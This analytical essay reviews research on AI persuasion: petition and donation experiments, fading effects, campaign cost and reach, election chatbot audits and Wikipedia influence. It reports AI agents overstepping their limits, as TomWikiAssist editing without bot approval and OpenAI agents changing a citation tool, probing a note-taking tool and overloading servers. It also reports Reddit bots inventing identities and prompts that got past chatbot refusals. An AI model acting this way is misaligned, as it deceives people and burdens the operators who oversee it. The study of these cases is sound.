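The researchers compared 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. How much a version or strategy raised support for the petition had little relation to how much it increased signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

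Those correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not people, so participants who came to favour a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. They are also imprecise, because a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to just over 0.5.

The results on information are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the two won about the same number of signatures. In the second, facts about the issue were among the best ways to raise support and the worst of the eight ways to win signatures:

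| Strategy | Increase in share who signed |
|---|---|
| Model chooses freely among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Lead the person from small agreements to a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Even the worst strategy had a large effect on signing, so the results don't show that information fails to lead to action. The choice of strategy mattered much less for signing than for support, where some strategies had no detectable effect.

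An exploratory analysis suggests why. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but they raised signing mostly among people who did. Someone who already thinks that farmers treat pigs badly needs a reason to fill in a form now, rather than more statistics. An experiment that records only ratings would miss the effect on him, since his rating hardly changes. This also matters for warnings about harm, because a model that converts almost nobody to a cause could still get its sympathisers to act.

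### Claude against professional fundraisers

After three studies comparing how well AI and humans change people's attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth on donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. All participants then chose how to split a £1 bonus between themselves and Save the Children.

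Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6). The bonus was £1, so these are increases of about 21p and 7p per participant. Most of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. Claude persuaded 6 more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers did. Even if each of those extra donors had given the full £1, they would account for only 6p of the 14.7p difference.

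The first version of the paper called AI "nearly 3x" as effective as the canvassers, and the current version calls it more than three times as effective. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because the control group had only 341 people, which leaves the canvassers' own effect uncertain. If Claude's lead stayed at 14.7 points, the ratio would be a little over 2 with the canvassers' effect at the top of its confidence interval and almost 11 with it at the bottom. The lead is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1 points) and is the better number to quote.

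The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, which they call impact efficacy. This instruction to give information seems to conflict with the petition results, but facts about impact differ from facts about the issue. For a hunger charity, a fact about the issue might be how many children go without breakfast, and a fact about impact might be how many breakfasts a pound buys. The donation study took the idea of using facts about impact from the petition study, which had tested it as a separate strategy.

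This makes the two results compatible, but it doesn't show that Claude outperformed the canvassers because it used facts about impact, since no version of Claude in the donation study used a different strategy. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about. The largest gap was for helping participants plan how to act, which Claude was not instructed to do. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

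### What a free pound can stand for

The donations were real, because participants lost whatever they gave. But the money came from a small bonus they had only just received, and they didn't have to hand over bank details or commit to a monthly payment. In its years with Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Getting someone to give 21p of a bonus is much easier, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation "low-stakes".

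The first petition experiment gives a hint about larger sums, because the researchers varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The conversations raised donations to the organisation by 4.9% of the bonus overall. For the £2 and £4 bonuses they raised them by 12p, or about 4% of the average amount. The effect therefore didn't collapse as the sum grew, but £4 is still far from a month's rent. (The effect was smaller than in the donation study probably in part because these models were asking for a signature, not for money.)

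The donation study is good evidence that a chatbot can get strangers to give a little money to a well-known charity, but weak evidence about what people would do with their life savings or whether a patient would stop taking a medicine. A closer substitute for those decisions would be to ask participants for a monthly donation from their own accounts and count how many are still paying after three months.

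### What is left after a month, and after ten

The follow-up surveys show that most of the effect on attitudes fades, though not all of it.

| What the conversation was about | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Harris against Trump | Just over 1 month | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| British policy issues, with newer models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
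| British policy issues, with human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The first row comes from the 19-model study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month.

The second row needs more care. Lin and colleagues reached 84% of their American participants again. Their main analysis estimates how much of each person's change straight after the conversation remained a month later. The result is 34%, or 25% if we assume that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first rating. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* cites the one-third figure as evidence against dismissing the shifts as fleeting.

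With that method, a careless answer can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a voter's real view is 60, but she clicks on 55 by accident. She then answers 60 after the conversation and again a month later. The analysis would show a five-point change that fully lasted, although the chatbot didn't change her view. Adjusting for the first rating, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this, because two people who both clicked on 55 may have had different real views.

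Comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups a month later avoids the problem. The gap between them was then 26% of the original 2.9 points, or about three-quarters of a point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that such a comparison often misses a real effect that has shrunk, and their simulations support this. So a quarter is a reasonable guess for how much of the effect lasted, but the true share could be zero.

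The last two rows come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from their comparisons of AI and human persuaders. Half had held their conversation at least ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

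The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it lost about 60% of its strength every month, as in the first row, only about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. But 14% did remain, which suggests that a large part of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

The part of the effect that lasted is also the best evidence that people weren't just being polite, because few people would still be trying to please a researcher ten months later. Some of what disappeared may have been politeness. If so, the share of real persuasion that lasted is somewhat higher than the measured percentages. The data can't show whether persuasion by AI lasts longer than persuasion by humans, because the human effect could have kept anywhere from none to about a quarter of its strength.

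Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in views on policy. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction in belief showed no sign of fading after two months. One possible reason is that people rarely hear a reply to a specific rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, while they keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue in the news.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the donation study a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time, so the study found no evidence of a lasting increase in generosity towards the charity. The difference between the two was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which rules out a lead close to the original one.

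### When fading matters

A payment, a vote or a signature on a petition stands even if the reason for it later fades. A charity, for example, keeps a donor's first donation even if the donor is no longer persuaded. For such acts, the size of the effect at the moment of decision matters, so timing is important. If between a quarter and two-fifths of a campaign chatbot's effect on voters remains after a month, a conversation on the eve of the election has two and a half to four times as much effect on the vote as one a month earlier. Timing matters in the same way for a bank transfer, which a fraud victim can complete before the conversation is over.

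The fading of a persuasive effect protects people more when the harm requires them to keep making the same choice. A patient persuaded to stop taking insulin faces the decision again every day and can change her mind or talk to a nurse, although even a few days without insulin can be dangerous. A donor who signs up for monthly payments can cancel. In such cases, a single conversation with an effect of two points after ten months is unlikely to do much harm. A chatbot that the person talks to every evening might do more, but Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question that still needs research.

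Because the effect of persuasion fades, a mandatory wait before a large transfer or a change of treatment could also protect people. It is unclear how long the wait should be. The follow-ups on politics and policy began only after a month, so they can't show whether most of the effect has gone by the next morning or is still there two weeks later.

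## From the paid study to ordinary life

How long an effect lasts matters only for people who saw the message. In the experiments so far, nearly all participants saw it, because researchers paid them to sit down and talk. Outside a study, people ignore text messages, skip adverts and use chatbots for unrelated things such as finding recipes.

### Receiving and accepting

Most claims about persuasive AI skip this step, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made it the centre of their estimate. They borrowed a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 divided persuasion into two steps. A voter first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in. Only then can she accept or reject it. A survey experiment measures acceptance among people who have already received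 the message, so it gives only half of this product:

**share persuaded = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it**

Suppose a chatbot wins over 20% of the people who talk to it but reaches only one voter in a hundred. It persuades 0.2% of voters. An advert that wins over just 1% of its viewers but reaches 60% of voters persuades 0.6%, three times as many. (In the expected-harm formula, *N* and *e* together stand for receiving.)

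Chen and colleagues first measured acceptance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an immigration policy in conversations with some of their 5,198 American participants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college aid and other benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained, a larger share than in the one-month follow-ups on British policy issues. However, a third of the participants did not return for the second survey. Another experiment replaced the long video with real campaign adverts, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

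If chatbots and adverts are equally good at getting people to accept a message, a campaign's choice between them depends on what it costs to get people to receive the message each way.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. (Simon gives the top of the range as $75, from the published version.) They used a simulation, but one division shows what such a figure depends on:

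**cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to receive the message ÷ effect on that person**

In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, gaining one supporter takes about eight conversations, so a cost of $48 to $74 per supporter works out to roughly $6 to $10 per conversation.

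The estimate therefore holds only if the effect in a paid survey is the same among people whom a campaign has to convince to chat. If those people are half as attentive and the effect halves, the cost per persuaded person doubles. "Persuaded" here means supporting a policy in a survey. If the same conversation changed votes by only one percentage point, each changed vote would cost $600 to $1,000. The cost of traditional methods would rise too, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either dollar figure.

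The price per conversation would also have to stay the same as a campaign grew. Chen and colleagues doubt that it would, because they think traditional persuasion is currently much easier to expand. A campaign may cheaply recruit a few thousand people willing to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot, but be unable to recruit a hundred thousand more. It would therefore be a mistake to divide a $10 million budget by $48 and predict 200,000 new supporters.

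However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the later comparison on immigration, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advert. If that advantage held and conversations cost the same, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third, to about $32 to $50. Better models lower the cost of acceptance, but they don't help with getting people's attention, which Simon considers the harder problem.

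### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for people's attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Such a company, or someone who had tampered with its model, could have the chatbot slip arguments into conversations that people started for other reasons.

Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the cost estimate, tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's initial view of it, without revealing that it was designed to do so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot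 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points. That conversation was about as effective as the chatbots in the advert comparison, so nothing suggests that this chatbot was unusually weak or its users unusually hard to persuade.

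The small effect of the stealth chatbot could mean that the policy hardly ever came up, or that the chatbot's arguments did little when it did. Kalla's abstract, the source of these figures, does not give the number of times the topic arose. Without it, the average fits any of these combinations:

| Share of people with whom the topic arose | Average effect on each of them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
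| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

The hidden arguments have a tenth of the effect of an open conversation in the first row, where everyone encounters them, and almost the same effect in the last row, where most people never do. Kalla emphasises exposure and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

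That is plausible, since few people discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot in a typical week. But the two kinds of persuasion also differed in other ways. A passing argument in a chat about something else is probably shorter than a conversation devoted to the policy. An argument made in the first week also had seven weeks to fade before the experiment ended.

The experiment's records could help separate these explanations. Some people in the unmodified group must also have raised the policy. Comparing the people who raised it in each group would be fair, because they did so before the chatbot could argue. A large difference between them would suggest that the average effect was small because exposure was low.

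If limited exposure kept the effect small, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy would have a larger effect, at least until its users noticed. In some uses, a chatbot wouldn't need to steer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied hidden promotion among 2,012 people who chose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot. Everyone who used the chatbot was there to choose a book, so it always had a chance to promote one. Similarly, a diabetic who asks a health chatbot about her insulin every morning gives it a daily chance to influence her, so Kalla's average is a poor guide to her risk.

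The average is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The true effect could be zero or several times the estimate, but even the top of that range is only about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

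On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so getting them to read counterarguments is hardly a problem. They award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies there written by language models, using accounts that posed as ordinary users.

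*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, describes software that screened out posts requiring knowledge of recent events. The software drafted 16 replies to each remaining post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply.

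| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, also using the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, trained on replies that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Human replies on the forum | 3% |

Personal details made replies barely more persuasive, as in the 19-model study, and the extra training seems to have made them less persuasive. The gap between AI and humans is harder to interpret because human users chose which posts to answer instead of being randomly assigned them, and they sometimes put in little effort. A fairer comparison is with the forum's experts, who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI replies that used personal details did better than about 98% of them.

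The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because the others had since disappeared from the forum. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 replies earned a delta. Even if none of the other replies had earned one, the overall rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate, so the missing posts alone probably don't explain the AI's lead. But a delta can mean that someone has reconsidered one detail, and people who post on this forum have asked to hear the other side. The experiment shows that covert AI arguments can work on willing listeners outside a paid study.

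None of those listeners had agreed to be in an experiment. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it only on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and according to the abstract, a member of the team checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

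That check evidently allowed a lot of lying. Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. In 43%, the chatbot made up an identity for itself, such as a profession, an ethnic group or an experience like surviving trauma. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, while only 4% claimed formal credentials. The chatbots cited outside sources more than human users did and were more adversarial.

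Reddit users therefore awarded the deltas in response to the arguments and invented identities combined. Jaidka and Ahmed examined only the text and did not test whether the false identities helped to win deltas. There is little evidence from elsewhere. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, half of the chatbots claimed to be human, and they were no more persuasive than those that said they were AI. But "I am human" is a much weaker claim than "I am a trauma counsellor". Until someone tests the effect of such false identities with consenting participants, the Reddit rates are better evidence about a chatbot that is free to lie than about one that isn't.

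### What chatbots told voters in 2026

Voters also seek chatbots out. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, without a campaign having to pay for his attention.

It is unclear how many people use AI for election information. According to CITP Blog, survey estimates for American adults range from 8% to 40%. Sources also differ in how they report the same Pew Research Center survey. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information. NPR gives 42% as the share of chatbot users, who make up about half of adults, so the share of all adults would be only about 21%.

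The Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the midterms found almost no outright voting advice. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD. Switching memory on shifted 19% of answers towards the user's party by one point or more on a seven-point scale, but it shifted 14% by as much in the other direction.

This is the reverse of what Kalla's stealth chatbot did. A chatbot that agrees with its users is unlikely to change their minds, but it may make them surer of what they already think. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people may leave such a conversation more confident without having learned much. The audit measured only the answers, so it can't show whether that happened.

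A finding about how a chatbot treats voters can go out of date within a fortnight. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a repeat of the audit with 167 users, about a week after the vote. This time the users asked whom they should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the vote. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Afterwards none did. The researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question made the difference.

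A finding may also hold for only one version of a product. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on a test in which the design studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Through developer interfaces, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT at first declined to choose, though the study's leader said that simple prompts got around the refusals. Forced choices are a poor guide to what ordinary users see, but these suggest that the models have strong leanings even when they decline to choose.

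Audits also differ on whether chatbots choose different sources for different users. The Princeton researchers found that the political leaning of ChatGPT's sources was about the same with memory on and off. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a remembered note that the user was a Republican made the first three sources lean further right. The shift was about as large as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The results may differ because the note stated the user's party outright, while the Princeton participants' real chat histories may have contained only hints of it.

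Some of the clearest risks to voters come from wrong information rather than persuasion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October. Of their answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three such answers and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the testing used the developer interface, but the nonprofit said its own comparison with the web version gave similar results.

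A voter who asks a chatbot for a deadline has no prior opinion about the date, so she has little reason to resist a wrong answer. If she acts on it, the chatbot has changed a belief and made her miss her chance to vote, which no test of how well the model argues would have predicted.

### Campaigns and influence operations

Developers restrict what political campaigns may do with their models. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, Anthropic bans automated campaign messages, personalised targeting and vote solicitation. OpenAI bans mass-producing campaign content and distributing it automatically, but allows campaigns to use its models for work that a person directs. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether the rules work, and a campaign can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers.

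CBS News reported that some American campaigns use chatbots to text voters. The best available figure for how many voters respond, about one conversation for every 86 texts, comes from a Democratic consultant who sells the service. He did not report how many of those conversations changed a vote.

Covert influence operations, such as foreign governments' networks of fake accounts, appear to face the same obstacle. Jaidka and Ahmed mention threat reports from 2024 about operators who used language models to write comments and invent personas. The comments were plausible, but the campaigns failed to attract an audience. However, such reports can cover only the operations that someone caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

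### How many votes?

The numbers in this section allow a rough estimate of reach in two hypothetical cases, both in a state with 3 million voters. In the first, a campaign texts each voter once and a chatbot answers those who reply. In the second, the maker of a popular chatbot secretly has it argue for one candidate whenever a user asks about the election.

| | Campaign texts voters | Maker slants its chatbot |
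|---|---|---|
| Voters (assumed) | 3 million | 3 million |
| Share who receive the message | 1 in 86, the consultant's rate | 4% to 20%: the 8% to 40% who use AI for election information, half of them with this chatbot (assumed) |
| People reached | 35,000 | 120,000 to 600,000 |
| Change in their votes | 1.5 pp | 1.5 pp |
| Votes gained | about 500 | 1,800 to 9,000 |

The 1.5 points are half the gap in stated votes for Harris between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups in the 2024 experiment. That is probably too high for ordinary life, because participants were paid to focus on the conversation and answered right after it. But it could be too low, since models have become more persuasive and a voter may ask a chatbot about an election many times. If a rival chatbot favors the other candidate, the two effects would partly cancel.

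Kalla's experiment offers a check on the second column. The stealth effect of one percentage point is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy, so it should be multiplied by the chatbot's total number of users. If half of the voters use chatbots and half of those use this one, the result is 7,500 people. That is within the table's range, although Kalla measured views on a policy rather than votes.

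On these assumptions, the chatbot's maker would gain up to about 17 times as many votes as the campaign would by text, without being any more persuasive. Even so, 9,000 votes are only 0.3% of the total, enough to decide a very close race but not most others.

### Is the persuasion missing?

If these figures are about right, AI persuasion would probably not be noticeable in an election. A good poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, ten times the largest effect in the table.

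This weakens an argument in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He accepts that chatbots out-persuade experts in studies, but argues that if they really had such power, we would see it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds no evidence of it, and concludes that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the world because, in the words of his subtitle, AIs "can't make you listen".

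The explanation fits the evidence on exposure well, but the conclusion is too strong. A chatbot could be as persuasive as the studies found and still have no visible effect if few people talk to it. The lack of visible effects counts against predictions of landslides but is weak evidence about effects of a few thousand votes. Kalla's experiment supports Tadepalli better, since it had a comparison group and could have detected a moderate effect. The Reddit experiment counts against an unqualified "no", though its audience had volunteered to be argued with.

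People who think the danger is real could reply that the effects exist but nobody has detected them, though that reply is weak unless they propose a way to detect them. For example, a campaign could choose at random which voters its chatbot texts, then compare the two groups' turnout in official records. Those records wouldn't show whom people voted for, but the campaign could ask both groups in a survey.

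Another reply is that it is still early. The 2026 midterms were the first since chatbots became widely used, and two leading developers forbid the most obvious uses in campaigns. This implies that measured effects will grow as more people turn to chatbots for political information. If the number of political conversations grew tenfold by the next presidential election and randomised tests still found no effect, this reply would be much harder to defend.

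The effects might also be concentrated in a few people. If Kalla's groups were equal in size, a one-point difference amounts to about ten people out of a thousand, and the average can't show whether everyone moved slightly or a handful moved a long way. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a possible future AI that works on one chosen person, that person's allies and everything they read, but it offers no data. If the target were a minister or a bank's head of security, the harm could be severe without any change in the polls, and an experiment on thousands of ordinary users would be the wrong way to look for it.

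## Applying the test to Wikipedia

The warning that a model could change beliefs by editing Wikipedia can mean that its edits would mislead readers, win over the volunteer editors, pile up faster than volunteers can check them, or change what other AI systems tell people. The best evidence for any of these versions is a randomised experiment in Ireland, which found that Wikipedia articles affect what judges write in their judgments. Judges are a small, powerful audience of the kind an election poll would miss.

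The evidence supports part of the first reading. Articles do influence what readers do later, but the experiments used accurate articles written by people. The second is plausible but untested. The third describes a real problem that has little to do with persuasive skill. For the fourth, there is evidence that Wikipedia text affects small models in training, but no evidence yet that edits to Wikipedia change what a popular chatbot's users believe.

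### Irish judges and 77 new articles

In early 2019, only nine decisions of the Irish Supreme Court had a Wikipedia article. For the experiment in *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), law students and a few lecturers wrote articles on 154 more decisions. The researchers published a random half and held back the rest.

The researchers first paired decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar numbers of past citations and similar press coverage. The same student wrote the articles on both decisions in a pair, and the researchers randomly chose which one to put online. The judges knew nothing about the experiment and went on deciding cases as usual.

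Before the experiment, judges cited the average decision about twice a year. A Wikipedia article added 0.064 citations a month, an increase of 39%, to almost three a year. Across the 77 published articles, that is about 59 extra citations a year. Based on the reported significance test, the true increase could be anywhere from about 5% to 73%. Roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the High Court, which hears cases first and has the heaviest workload. The researchers found no clear effect in the two higher courts.

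The articles also affected the judges' wording. Thompson and colleagues used software to compare the language of each article with that of judgments citing the same decision. The two were more alike when the article was online, even after the researchers removed the article's quotations from the decision. So some of the students' own phrasing or analysis seems to have reached the judgments.

It is less clear who had been reading Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues argue that it was judges or their clerks. If only the lawyers had used it, they reason, lawyers on both sides would have found cases there, and judges would have rejected some of those cases and followed others. Approving citations rose, but disapproving ones did not. However, only 2% of all citations were disapproving, compared with 12% approving, so if both kinds had risen by the same percentage, the extra disapproving citations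 would have been too few to detect. The similar wording doesn't show who read Wikipedia either, because a barrister could have paraphrased it in a written argument that the judge then drew on.

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, reports the same pattern and calls courts "high-stakes settings where norms are supposed to restrict their use". Few chatbot experiments are as realistic as this one, since its outcome comes from the records of working courts. But a citation does not show that an article changed the verdict, and the researchers did not test whether any did. Supervised law students also made the articles as accurate as they could, so the articles may have improved the judgments by pointing busy judges to relevant decisions. The experiment shows how a false article could do harm, but not how often a judge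 or lawyer would miss the error.

### Why a short summary can have so much influence

The articles did not have to argue for anything. A judge or lawyer who searched for the name of a decision almost always found its Wikipedia article at the top of the results, so the articles avoided the problem of reaching people that limits persuasive chatbots. The 77 articles had received only 56,733 views by January 2022, or roughly 30 a month each, but some readers were evidently writing judgments or preparing cases.

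An earlier trial in chemistry had a similar design. According to Associations Now (2017), the researchers wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover and uploaded half of them. MIT CSAIL, where one of the researchers works, says the uploaded articles averaged 4,400 views a month. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, found that scientists then used the ideas in those articles more in their own papers. Papers cited in the articles also gained citations. In a third trial, which Thompson and colleagues describe in their work on judges, other researchers added information about tourist sites to cities' Wikipedia pages, and more tourists stayed overnight in those cities.

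All three trials added information where there had been little or none. A reader who learns that a court decision or a castle exists can act on that knowledge without changing any opinion. Slanting an established article is harder, because its readers may already know the subject and other editors may be watching the page. The trials are therefore a better guide to what a model could do with an obscure subject than with a famous one. Thompson and colleagues note that articles on obscure subjects often reflect the views of only one or two contributors.

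Readers usually can't tell who wrote an article, so the same text should affect them equally whether a law student or a model wrote it. It matters more whether a model's text would stay online long enough for anyone to read it.

### Can a model talk its way past the editors?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can remove a slanted sentence, so a model that could persuade them to keep it would be more dangerous than one that only wrote well. Nobody appears to have measured whether editors accept a model's arguments more often than a person's.

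The closest documented case involves an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. The agent began editing English Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). It wrote articles on subjects such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise very capable AI systems. Its user page disclosed that it used AI, and editors let some of its changes stand.

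Around 6 March, one of its articles was flagged as probable AI output, and editors questioned the agent on its talk page, where users leave messages for an account. It replied that it had not applied for the approval that bots need, and that the rules could plausibly be read as allowing it to go ahead without approval. An administrator blocked it. The agent then published blog posts in which it accepted the block as fair but complained that the editors had asked about its independence rather than the quality of its edits.

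In this case, a model presented its arguments to the people who would decide, and they rejected them. But the dispute was mainly about permission, so the rejection is weak evidence about whether the agent could have defended a slanted sentence. The arguments also may not have been the model's own. Republic World's *Wikipedia Banned an AI Bot from Writing Articles* points out that the developer who ran the agent may have influenced what it did. The edits that survived aren't evidence of persuasion either, since an edit can stay up because nobody has examined it.

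An agent that hid that it was an AI might do better. The AI accounts on Reddit often appealed to personal experience, but that should carry less weight on Wikipedia, where editors expect published sources. To win an argument there, a model would probably have to quote real sources selectively or cite sources that editors can't easily check.

Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone by asking experienced editors to judge old disputes in which a model had rewritten some of the arguments and a skilled human editor had rewritten others. They would record which version of the disputed sentence the editors would keep. If the model's arguments won more often than the human's, especially when defending sentences that specialists had judged misleading, that would be the first direct evidence for this reading of the warning.

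### When volunteers can't keep up

A false sentence can stay in a Wikipedia article without persuading any editor if no editor checks it. Wikipedia's communities have responded to this danger mainly by restricting AI text of any quality. In March 2026, editors of English Wikipedia voted 40 to 2 to ban using language models to write or rewrite articles. According to IBTimes UK, the policy's stated reason is that such text often breaks the rules on verifiability, neutrality and original research. People may still use AI for translation and basic copy-editing if they check the result.

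The German-language Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in early 2026, after about two-thirds of voters supported it. Bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht* (2026) reports on its enforcement against a user who had created 377 articles within a few months and said that he worked with ChatGPT. The community partly blocked him, but he reportedly continued to add AI text. In 69 minutes on the night of 26 June, an administrator deleted over 150 articles, most of them by this user, and almost always gave "AI-generated text" as the reason.

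The administrator needed less than half a minute per article, but by then some of the text had probably been online for months. This supports the worry about volume, since one person with a chatbot produced articles faster than the community dealt with them. It doesn't show that readers formed false beliefs, because the articles broke a rule about how people may write them, whether or not they contained errors. The deletions also meant that readers who looked up the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua in late June, the month the American military killed its leader, found no article. Volunteers have since rewritten that article and some of the others.

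A count of deleted articles can't show how much AI text remains, since it includes only what editors noticed. To find out how long errors last, researchers could take a random sample of articles and ask specialists to mark the false statements. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, so researchers could look up when each error appeared. They could also check whether errors in probable AI text survive longer than those in human text. Without such figures, any value used for the number of people reached in the expected-harm formula is a guess.

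### The OpenAI agents of 2026

A more dramatic case is weak evidence for any of the four readings. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* that agents from OpenAI had apparently edited Wikimedia sites without approval. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, areas set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably in an attempt to use it to fetch data from other websites.

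The agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. They made millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the foundation's services in May. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

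The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data. General readers never saw the edits, so they can't have been misled by them. The harm was to the foundation's servers and to the people who had to investigate. Limits on what agents can access might have prevented this harm, but better safeguards against persuasion would not have.

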